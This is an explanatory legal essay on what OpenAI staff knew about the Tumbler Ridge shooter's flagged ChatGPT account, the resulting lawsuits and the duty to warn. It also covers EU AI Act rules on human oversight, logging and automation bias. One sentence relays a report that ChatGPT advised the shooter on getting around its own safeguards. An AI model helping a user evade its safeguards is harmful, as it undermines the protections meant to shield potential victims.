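| June 2025 | Staff reviewed the account | Admitted |
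| June 2025 | Employees discussed telling Canadian police | Reported |
| June 2025 | The investigations team recommended telling the RCMP | Alleged |
| June 2025 | The global affairs team overruled the recommendation | Alleged; OpenAI denies that the team's head was involved |
| June 2025 | OpenAI banned the account and made no police report | Admitted |
| After the ban | Van Rootselaar used a second account | Admitted |
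| 10 February 2026 | Van Rootselaar killed eight people and herself | Reported by police |
| After the shooting | OpenAI discovered the second account and gave it to the police | OpenAI's account |
| April 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised | Admitted |

Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to The Standard's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting*. He confirmed that OpenAI made no report, but did not concede that the law required one or that anyone at OpenAI knew of a plan.

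### What the alert established

According to one of the April lawsuits, the software assigned the account to the category "gun violence activity and planning". Like the "A1" on Luke Wilson's attachments, this label indicated what kind of material staff could expect but not what the messages said. No person had yet concluded that Van Rootselaar was planning anything.

The alert was also weak evidence of a plan, because attackers are rare and many people write about violence for other reasons, such as working on a novel or being angry. Suppose ChatGPT has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning an attack. If the software flagged 45 of those 50 and one in 100,000 of everyone else, it would produce about 5,045 alerts, and fewer than one in a hundred would concern a real attacker. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would probably give a similar result.

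An alert like this is a good reason to read the messages. If OpenAI had left the alert unread, the plaintiffs would have had to argue that the company had constructive knowledge. O'Leary's letter makes that argument unnecessary for the first account, at least for what the reviewers read.

### What the reviewers knew

The reviewers had actual knowledge of the messages they read. It is not publicly established whether they read the account's whole history or only the flagged passages. Even a reviewer who read everything would have seen only what Van Rootselaar typed, and would have had to infer whether she meant it and whether she could get a gun.

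In March, CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI* reported the further claim that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was planning, long in advance, an attack with many victims. That could be true of June 2025, when OpenAI closed the first account, only if Van Rootselaar already had a plan and the messages revealed it. If she decided on the attack in January 2026, nobody could have known of it in June.

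OpenAI's position is that reviewers did not find planning that was both credible and imminent. They may still have found credible planning for an attack that was months away. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria "more flexible" because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. This suggests that the reviewers in June 2025 were looking for those details, and that a serious threat without a date could have fallen below the threshold.

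If the plaintiffs are right that the investigators found a credible threat, those employees were aware of a serious risk. A jury could then find that violence was foreseeable, as negligence requires, or that whoever ignored the warning was reckless. But awareness of that risk would not prove that the employees knew of a plan to attack a school.

That gap matters more to the claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting, which WYSO reports was part of the April lawsuits. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court held that an aider must have actual knowledge of the specific wrong it helps to commit, and that a general suspicion that a customer is doing something illegal is not enough. Timing is also a problem for the plaintiffs, who would have to show that someone knew what the help was for when it was given. According to OpenAI, the staff who knew about Van Rootselaar closed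 the account they knew about, and her later conversations with ChatGPT took place on another account that no employee had connected to her.

### When leaders disagree with reviewers

The law imputes the reviewers' knowledge of the messages to OpenAI because assessing such messages was their job. The company would still have that knowledge even if a manager disagreed with them. The plaintiffs would not need the disputed doctrine of collective knowledge, since the reviewers had both the alert and the messages in front of them.

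The reviewers' conclusion is harder to attribute to OpenAI. "She wrote that she wanted to shoot people" is a fact about a message, but "this is a credible threat" is a judgement, and people in the same company can judge the same message differently. If the investigators did recommend a police report, OpenAI knew that its own specialists considered the threat credible. That does not mean the specialists were right or that the company as a whole believed them.

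Overruling a reviewer can be reasonable, because a manager may know how many similar accounts turned out to be harmless, while an investigator concentrates on one frightening account. But a manager who decides from a two-line summary knows less about the user than the person she overrules. The reason for overruling also matters. If leaders thought the messages were probably fantasy, they were assessing the danger. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the complaints instead accuse OpenAI's leaders of protecting its reputation, and allege that the risk of deaths either "never factored into the calculation" or was one the leaders accepted for that purpose.

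The plaintiffs say that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone under him made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but lack direct evidence for. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original referral decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors played no part.

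In the statements that WYSO and The Straits Times quote, Kwon did not say whether the investigators had recommended a police report. If they had, and Kwon's staff rejected the recommendation based on the evidence, the plaintiffs would be right that there was a disagreement but wrong about Lehane. If the investigators themselves decided that the account fell below the threshold, there was no disagreement.

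Which employee decided makes little difference to a negligence claim, because OpenAI is legally responsible for all of them. But it could affect the size of an award. Under California law, a company generally owes punitive damages for an employee's misconduct only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in, authorised or ratified it. Proof that a senior executive had knowingly rejected the investigators' warning would help to meet that requirement.

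### The second account

OpenAI says that its system for catching banned users who open new accounts missed Van Rootselaar, and that staff found her second account only after her name became public. If that is correct, nobody at OpenAI had actual knowledge of the account before the shooting, although the company's servers held every message. Adding up what different employees knew would therefore not help the plaintiffs.

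Constructive knowledge depends on how easily staff could have found the second account. OpenAI found it once it had her name, so something must have connected it to her, but O'Leary does not explain what. If both accounts used the same phone number, an ordinary comparison could have linked them on the day she opened the second one. If the link came from information available only after the shooting, the company had much less reason to know about the account.

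The families' lawyers allege that OpenAI tells people it has banned for dangerous behaviour how to resume using ChatGPT, including how to get around a 30-day suspension. If so, OpenAI had reason to expect that some banned users would return, but that does not show it knew this user had. The allegation better supports the claim that the ban was an inadequate precaution, which the plaintiffs can argue without proving that anyone knew of the second account.

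### When the referral rule changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police under its newer rules "if it were discovered today". She said the company had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, but OpenAI did not answer.

The date could matter because, if OpenAI adopted the new criteria in October 2025, it would have held the records of an account that met its own test for a police report for about four months. Someone would have had to reopen the file to notice. A company does not automatically have to reconsider every old decision when it changes a rule, but accounts banned for violence are the obvious ones to reconsider, and a reviewer who had already recommended reporting this one might have remembered it.

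The date of the change also affects what a jury may hear. In American federal courts, plaintiffs cannot prove negligence by pointing to a precaution the defendant took after the injury. The rule exists so that companies are not afraid to make improvements, and it does not cover changes made before the injury. If OpenAI relaxed its criteria before 10 February, the plaintiffs could try to cite that as evidence that it already knew the old threshold was too high.

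### The lawsuits so far

Fortune (2026) reports that the parents of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old pupil with critical injuries, filed a lawsuit in the Supreme Court of British Columbia on 9 March. On 29 April, families filed seven lawsuits in the federal court in San Francisco, including one on Gebala's behalf. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the families accused OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a dangerously defective version of ChatGPT.

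On 2 September, students, teachers and a principal who were present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints in the same court. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new cases, saying it had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. According to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, the province claims that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by following its human reviewers' advice, and wants the company to pay for a new school.

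On the day the thirty complaints arrived, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the first seven cases, arguing that British Columbia was a better place to hear them. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company had filed dozens of such motions by 18 September. American judges can decline a case if a foreign court is available and clearly more convenient. The deaths occurred in British Columbia, and the injured and most of the witnesses are there.

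The province replied that the decision not to report was made in California. It also argued that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Another reason is probably that a Canadian court would be likely to award much less. But the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) that less favourable foreign law ordinarily carries little weight in deciding whether a case should be heard abroad, so the evidence argument helps the province more.

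As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided where the cases should be heard or whether OpenAI is liable. Sending them to Canada would not settle what the company knew.

### Who has been sued personally

Altman is a defendant in the California cases, but the plaintiffs did not sue Lehane. None of the coverage names an individual reviewer as a defendant. When the thirty complaints arrived, the Government of British Columbia (2026) said it wanted to hold OpenAI "and its decision-makers" accountable.

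Under California law, a company officer is liable only if he personally takes part in a wrong, for instance by directing or authorising it, so running OpenAI does not by itself make Altman liable. As with the Medicare intrusion, the law would not impute the staff's knowledge to him. The plaintiffs therefore allege that he and Lehane approve decisions about police referrals and that he ratified this one. They will need evidence of what somebody told Altman in June 2025. His apology ten months later shows only that he knew about the account by then.

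A reviewer who recommended a police report would have a good defence to any claim against her, even though she knew more about the messages than anyone above her. She did her job and had no authority to make the final decision. She could have phoned the RCMP herself, but it would be harsh to hold an employee liable for following her employer's confidentiality rules when her managers considered the threat too weak to report. Rafaela Vasquez, by comparison, had full authority to stop the Uber car and failed to watch the road.

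### What the chat logs can prove

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to let OpenAI and Altman keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She held that they had not shown compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access to court records. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law restricting the disclosure of electronic communications. But the RCMP had not asked for secrecy, the province opposed secrecy, and OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

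Corley allowed the parties to black out practical advice on making explosives and other weapons. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she also protected one person's name. She ordered the parties to file otherwise unredacted complaints by 8 December and to negotiate separately over the exhibit containing the full logs.

She described ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue in these cases". The logs are direct evidence of those responses but only indirect evidence of what the reviewers knew, because the logs may include messages that no employee opened. To prove what the reviewers knew, the plaintiffs need the internal review records, which should show who opened which messages and what they recommended. The difference is greatest for the second account, because its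 logs could be horrifying without being evidence of what any employee knew before the shooting.

### The duty to warn

Even if the reviewers knew a lot, the plaintiffs must still show that OpenAI had a duty to act on that knowledge. In California and British Columbia, a person who learns that someone may hurt a stranger generally has no legal duty to warn anyone. The main exceptions apply when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, or has helped to create the danger.

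The best-known precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The psychologist had alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man, but nobody warned the woman or her family. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A therapist who carelessly misses the danger can therefore be liable on the basis of constructive knowledge.

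The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI resembled the therapist because a troubled user confided in its product, it employed specialists to assess threats, and it could easily have called the police. But OpenAI did not agree to treat Van Rootselaar, and it had no clinician who had met her. The later case of *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) is another obstacle. A county released a violent teenager who had said he would kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and he killed a five-year-old within a day. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. If Van Rootselaar's messages did not identify a person or a school, OpenAI will rely on that decision.

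If ChatGPT's answers made the attack more likely, OpenAI helped to create the danger, and the plaintiffs would not need to prove a special relationship to establish a duty of care. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* refers to a *Mother Jones* report that the chatbot advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards. A claim about defective design would depend on how OpenAI built and tested ChatGPT, so the plaintiffs could win it even if no reviewer had opened the account.

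The Canadian lawyer Lee argues in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. A judge who recognised the duty would have to say which companies owe it and how alarming a message must be to trigger it.

### False alarms and privacy

*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes OpenAI's 2025 threshold for reporting as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". This resembles the Supreme Court of Canada's test in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). The court allowed a psychiatrist to reveal what a defendant had told him for use in the defence, because there was a clear and imminent risk of serious harm to an identifiable group. OpenAI can say that it borrowed a respectable standard, but the court was deciding when a professional may break one of the strictest forms of confidentiality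 in law. A conversation with a chatbot has weaker protection, so the threshold for reporting it should be lower.

False alarms are a better argument for a high threshold. Suppose reviewers read all 5,045 alerts in the earlier example, correctly refer 36 of the 45 attackers to the police, and wrongly refer one in twenty of the other 5,000 users. The police would receive 286 reports, and about seven in eight would concern someone who was not planning an attack. Officers might visit an innocent person because of a short story, and a visit to someone in a mental health crisis can end badly. People who expect to be reported may also stop confiding in a chatbot, including some it could have directed to help.

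Still, reports that are right one time in eight would be very useful to the police if the alternative was 36 undetected attackers. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on what officers do with a report, since a quiet check of gun licences harms innocent people much less than a raid. Reporting only when an attack seems imminent reduces false alarms, but it also excludes anyone planning months ahead.

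The families' lawyers claim that OpenAI stayed silent because "reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". They present this as evidence of a bad motive, but it also supports OpenAI's defence. If thousands of accounts were as alarming as this one, hardly any of their owners went on to kill, so the messages were poor evidence of a plan.

The same number would make it harder for OpenAI to defend a policy of reporting nobody. Suppose 3,000 users each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying out an attack. The probability that at least one would attack is $1 - 0.999^{3000}$, or about 95%. On those assumptions, OpenAI's leaders could have been nearly certain that the policy would eventually leave the police unaware of an attacker, even though they could not have known it would be Van Rootselaar. Blake Wills had that kind of knowledge about the students of Captain Cook College.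 Such knowledge supports a complaint about OpenAI's referral system better than a claim that the company knew of this particular plan.

Geist, a Canadian law professor, would rather require companies to be open about their standards than make them report users to the police. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to leaving the decision to companies that profit from the product. He told NPR that the episode shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Publishing the standards would let outsiders criticise a reporting threshold before someone dies, but it would not have brought this account to the RCMP's attention. A reporting law would have done so only if its threshold covered serious threats without a date.

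The plaintiffs must also prove that a report would have made a difference. They need to show that the RCMP would have had legal grounds to act on messages from June 2025, and that its actions would have prevented the shooting eight months later. The plaintiffs have a plausible case if officers could have removed guns from the shooter's home or arranged treatment, but if officers could only have spoken to her and closed the file, OpenAI may not be liable for failing to report, even if it knew everything the plaintiffs allege.

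## The EU AI Act's two verifiers: a law that puts reviewers' names in the log

The families suing OpenAI need the company's internal records to find out who reviewed the shooter's account. The EU's AI Act will require the logs of one kind of AI system to identify the reviewers. The Act entered into force in 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Most of its duties fall on the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it.

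### Two people must confirm a match

The rule covers remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. It does not cover software that only checks whether someone is who she claims to be, such as the face lock on a phone. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, bars a deployer from acting on a match unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

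The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions but are not binding, give the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason for the rule. A recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. This weakens the safeguard, because an operator searching for somebody may want the match to be right.

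### A match at the factory gate

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), illustrates the logging rules with a facial-recognition system that records employees' attendance. Suppose a factory uses such a system to film people as they walk in. At 8.40 it matches a face to Marek, whose shift began at 8.00, and the factory wants to deduct forty minutes' pay. Ana and Ben, who now work in the factory's personnel office, each compare the image with Marek's staff photograph and click "Confirm". Article 14(5) then no longer prevents the factory from making the deduction.

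The European Commission's *Article 12* lists four things that the system must at least be able to record.

| Required record | Entry for Marek's match |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each use of the system | 5 March, 7.30 to 9.30 |
| Reference database | Staff photographs |
| Input that led to a match | Gate camera image from 8.40 |
| People involved in verifying the result | Ana and Ben |

A log with the reviewers' names provides more than the court had in Luke Wilson's case, where the evidence did not show which Google employee had classified the original images. If Marek complains that the man in the image is his brother, investigators will know whom to question.

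They will not know much about what Ana and Ben did. The log records when the system was in use, which doesn't show whether Ana studied the image for two minutes or clicked after one second. The four required records do not include either reviewer's answer, so Ben's name could appear even if he had rejected the match. AESIA's example log adds the system's result, its confidence level and details of the camera, but no separate answer from each reviewer. Ana may have confirmed the match without examining it, just as the doctors and lawyers signed documents without reading them.

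The log also does not have to record whether Ben saw Ana's answer before he gave his own. Suppose each of them notices 60% of false matches when working alone. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of false matches. But if Ben sees that Ana has clicked "Confirm", and therefore accepts 90% of the false matches she missed, both will miss 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. The four log entries would be identical in both cases. The word "separately" implies that Ben must make his own check, but Article 14(5) does not expressly forbid him to see Ana's answer first.

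The workload could make superficial checks more likely. If 500 employees arrive and leave each day, and the factory uses every match to calculate pay, Ana and Ben have to make 2,000 checks between them. At ten seconds each, that is more than five and a half hours of comparing faces.

### The exception for police and borders

EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule as disproportionate. The exemption covers the uses in which a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. An officer who has to act within minutes may have no colleague available to check a match, but that is a poor reason to exempt searches of old recordings, where a second check would usually be little trouble.

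The European Commission's *Article 26* generally requires police to get authorisation from a court or similar authority within 48 hours when they search recordings for a particular suspect. It also bars them from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position "based solely on" the system's output, so a person still has to consider something else.

But that person's name may not be in the log. Article 12 requires the system to identify the people who verify a result "as referred to in Article 14(5)", so it is unclear whether the system must identify anybody if national law removes the two-person check. The police must document each use in their file, but Article 26 does not expressly require them to name the officer who checked the match.

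### The duties for other high-risk systems

The Act also classes other systems as high-risk, including many that companies use to select job applicants or assess credit. Ana and Ben's bank would have to follow these rules for software that scores loan applicants. But the Act's list of high-risk uses excludes the detection of financial fraud, so the rules would not apply to the software that gave the transfer a score of 91.

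Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables reviewers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
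- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A deployer that gives a reviewer only forty seconds to check a complicated loan application has arguably not given her that support, even if she is well trained.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months can be too short. OpenAI's staff reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account about eight months before the shooting, so a company that deleted such records after six months could not have proved after the shooting who had read what.

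None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk duties had been due to start in August 2026 for most systems, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendments appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, deployers' duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

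The amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but weakened a general duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 still requires deployers of high-risk systems to choose reviewers who have the necessary training.

### Who answers for a false match

Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 place duties on the provider and the deployer, so they do not make Ana or Ben personally liable for confirming a false match. Regulators can fine a provider or deployer up to 15 million euros or, for a large company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, so an employee is not a deployer. But a self-employed recruiter who buys hiring software and checks its proposals herself is both deployer and reviewer, and a regulator could fine her as the deployer.

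Reviewers may still face discipline at work or a negligence claim under national law. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that if the system causes harm, how closely a person followed the instructions will matter. AESIA's separate guide to human oversight goes further, describing final responsibility for a decision as "inherent to the people who interact with the high-risk system". The guide has no legal force. That description is reasonable as a warning to stay alert, but it has no basis as a statement about liability in Article 14, which tells providers how to design their systems.

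The oversight articles do not impute one person's knowledge to another either, but Article 26 contains a duty that depends on knowledge. A deployer must suspend a system and inform the regulator and the provider or distributor if it has "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk even when people use it as instructed. The Act does not specify whose knowledge counts as the deployer's. If Ana notices that the software repeatedly confuses dark-skinned employees with one another, a court would probably count her knowledge as the factory's, because looking for such faults is her job. The case would be harder if Ana had noticed several false matches and only Ben knew that all the employees concerned had dark skin, since courts disagree about combining employees' knowledge.

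One organisation's awareness could start another's reporting deadline. Article 73, as adopted in 2024, gives a provider at most 15 days in most cases to report a serious incident, counted from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. On one reading, the provider's 15 days can start when only the deployer knows. On a narrower reading, the quoted words apply only to a deployer that has to report the incident itself because it cannot reach the provider.

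### A law that names a psychological bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. It requires the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions, to enable awareness of automation bias. But they say that tiredness, workload and time pressure also cause the bias, and that the deployer has more control over those. They argue that a deployer should share the duty as far as it controls the causes, because Article 26 already requires it to provide training and support.

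Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot just print a warning without regard to whether anyone takes it in, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They think evidence of automation bias could itself help prove a breach. This is convincing if the provider designed a screen that shows a large green "MATCH" and a tiny photograph, but less so if the provider designed a good screen and the deployer then told reviewers to clear a match every three seconds.

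Proving the bias would also be difficult. If Ana confirms one false match, she may have trusted the machine too much, or the two faces may have been nearly indistinguishable. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that researchers usually need many decisions to establish a bias. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine reviewers' working conditions. These experts could check decision time stamps for signs of inattention, although Article 12's minimum list does not require a time for each verification.

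For some decisions, people disagree about what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss hiring software whose provider considers a selection fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails that test. A reviewer may still conclude that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law does not require her to use the provider's formula. Her approval is then poor evidence of automation bias.

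AESIA suggests a forced error mode, in which the system produces wrong outputs to test its users. This avoids both problems, because the tester knows the right answers and can collect many decisions. If Ana accepts thirty of forty planted false matches, the factory knows that she misses most errors under those conditions. It still would not know why she confirmed Marek's match, but if it left her on the job without changing anything, it could hardly claim that it did not expect such errors.

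### How often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made twelve of the other forty incorrect. The table shows the average share of mammograms that the radiologists assessed correctly.

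| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group resisted wrong suggestions far better than the others, but still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. The doctors were looking at the relevant images, so failure to open a file does not explain their errors.

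An older experiment is closer to the work of the two verifiers. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and colleagues tested people on lists of possible matches that software had picked from a database of passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students, while specially trained facial examiners did better by about 20 percentage points. Ana and Ben's task would be easier, since they judge one proposed match instead of choosing from a list. But the result suggests a deployer cannot assume someone has the "necessary competence" just because she has done the job for years.

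Such results affect what a court can say a reviewer should have known. If Ana compared the faces carefully and still accepted the match, she had actual knowledge of what the image looked like but not of the error. A court could hardly find that she had constructive knowledge of it either if most competent reviewers would have missed it too. The factory is in a weaker position, because it could have tested its reviewers and learned how often they miss errors.

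### When the score is already the decision

European data protection law raises the earlier question of whether a human made the decision at all. Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, with exceptions for some contracts, consent and decisions that legislation allows. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice had to decide whether a credit score could be such a decision when a bank employee formally made the final one.

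SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked what information SCHUFA held about her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it made no decisions, since the lender decided whether to grant a loan.

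The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise the applicant could not get a proper explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing. The Court made SCHUFA answerable as the one that had in effect decided, rather than treating the lender as knowing SCHUFA's formula.

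The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Agreement alone is weak evidence of strong reliance, because a loan officer who judged every application perfectly on her own would agree 95% of the time with a score that is right 95% of the time. Cases in which other evidence clearly contradicted the score would be more useful. If she followed the score in nearly all of those too, her part in the decision was probably nominal.

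Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation can meet the AI Act's requirements on automation bias and training and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank could therefore appoint a competent reviewer, warn her about automation bias and log her name, and still fall under that article's prohibition because she almost always follows the score.

### Matching responsibility to what a reviewer can do

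Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that the law should distinguish between kinds of human involvement when it sets requirements and assigns responsibility. They borrow their categories from the theory of computation, treating the human as someone a program consults. Let $m(x)$ be the machine's output for an input $x$, and $h$ the human's judgement.

| Kind of involvement | What the person can do | Final output | Example: planning a car journey |
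|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine finish or stop it | $m(x)$ or nothing | Accept or reject one route |
| Endpoint action | Make one choice at the end | $h(m(x))$ | Choose one of several routes |
| Involved interaction | Answer repeated questions that change what the machine does next | Depends on the whole exchange | Settle times, stops and priorities along the way |

Chiodo and colleagues count a question to the human as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and they don't count a power to stop the machine. By that definition, Ana and Ben perform trivial monitoring, because they can only confirm a match or block it. Chiodo and colleagues think trivial monitoring is not enough for the "effective" oversight that Article 14 requires, yet the article's strictest safeguard is a veto. The label "trivial" describes how little the human contributes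 to the machine's calculation, but it is a poor guide to the value of a veto, which can save an innocent person from losing pay or being banned from a building. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that a person who can only stop the process still has a crucial safety role.

They prefer more involvement because a reviewer who sees only a finished output often cannot tell how the machine reached it. Asking it repeated questions would show her which factors matter and let her object to an improper one, such as religion. But the more often the human and the machine influence each other, the harder it is to establish whose contribution caused any harm. An organisation may therefore have to choose between a process that people can explain and one in which they can easily assign responsibility.

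For cases where nobody can trace the cause, Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British litigation over asbestos. Some workers with mesothelioma, a cancer, had breathed in asbestos while working for several employers, and nobody could prove which exposure had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each responsible employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Parliament reversed that result for mesothelioma the same year, because a victim could go partly unpaid if one of the employers no longer existed. The comparison is also difficult because a court can estimate exposure from years of employment but has no similar measure of how much a reviewer's answer influenced an AI system's next question.

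Chiodo and colleagues mainly want to stop companies from using reviewers as scapegoats, with an exception for people who acted maliciously or with serious negligence. They class Rafaela Vasquez's role in the Uber car as trivial monitoring, but she could brake and steer, which gave her far more control over the outcome than that label suggests. Responsibility should depend on what a person could do in practice, and the computational category is only a rough guide to that.

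Four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024), which Chiodo and colleagues also discuss, are more helpful. On this account, a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if she understands it well enough, has enough self-control to act on her judgement, has the power to intervene and shares the aims of the oversight. A Cigna doctor with thousands of unread files may have had the formal power to reject the software's proposals but not the time to understand them. It is fair to blame someone like Vasquez for failing to use an ability she had. If a reviewer lacked the ability because her employer withheld information, time or authority, the employer should answer for the result.

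The people with the relevant ability may not be reviewing individual decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct single outputs from those who monitor the system's performance over many cases and those who enforce legal requirements. Suppose the factory's engineers see from monthly figures that one in five of the gate camera's matches after dark is wrong, but Ana and Ben never receive the figures. The engineers do not know that Marek's match is false and cannot cancel his pay deduction, but they can replace the camera or warn the reviewers. They should be held responsible if they do neither.

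## How an oversight log should record what was known and by whom

An investigator has to find out who had seen the gate camera's error figures to decide whether the factory's engineers or its reviewers should be held responsible for Marek's false match. She could not learn this from the four log entries that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires, because they cover only the match and the people who verified it. She would need a fuller oversight log that records what the system did, what information it held, what it showed each reviewer, and what each reviewer decided.

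### When a log can answer a legal question

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a test for whether a log contains enough to answer a yes-or-no question about a specific event, such as whether protected data left a company. The log must label events in the categories the law uses and record the relation on which the answer depends. An entry that reads "file sent, 10.14" fails because it does not show whether the file contained protected data or went to an address outside the company.

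One of Janssen's worked questions is "Was a human able to intervene?" The answer depends on whether somebody had the authority to stop the action and enough time to use it. A plain log shows only that the action happened, when, and whether the system permitted it. Suppose the logs of two banks both read "payment proposed 10.14.05, approved 10.14.16, sent 10.14.17". At one bank, clicking "Reject" would have stopped the payment, but at the other it would only have filed a comment and the payment would still have gone out. The answer differs between the two banks, so nobody can work it out from the log alone.

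Under Janssen's formal definition, a record $E$ answers a question $D$ if some procedure $f$ gives the correct answer, $f(E)$, in every case the question covers. No such procedure exists if two cases produce the same record but have different answers.

Janssen claims only that the labels and relations are necessary. A log with both may still be incomplete or false, and Janssen describes the benefit as "legibility, not truthfulness". Janssen's report has a single author and contains no test results. It describes a planned experiment in which three panels of specialists would answer the same questions. The first panel would see a plain log, the second would also see how the events were connected, and the third would see the legal labels as well. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, Janssen would accept that the criterion was false or trivial.

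The logic is sound but unsurprising, since no one can learn from a record what it leaves out. The argument also sets a stricter standard than courts do. A judge can combine a plain log with testimony or video, as investigators did after the Tempe crash, and decide what probably happened. Even a perfectly labelled log can show only what was in front of a reviewer and what she did, so it cannot settle whether she had actual knowledge, which depends on what was in her mind.

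Labels can also mislead. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes a product from the coding tool Cursor that checks software changes against criteria the user configured once and records the result as an approval. Anyone who reads only the word "approved" might assume a person had checked the change. Legal categories also differ between laws, so a company with an unread alert can count as aware of a problem under one rule but not under another. It is therefore safer to record plain facts, such as who or what approved an action and when, and to add legal labels separately. Janssen's criterion permits this because it does not require a particular format.

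### What to record

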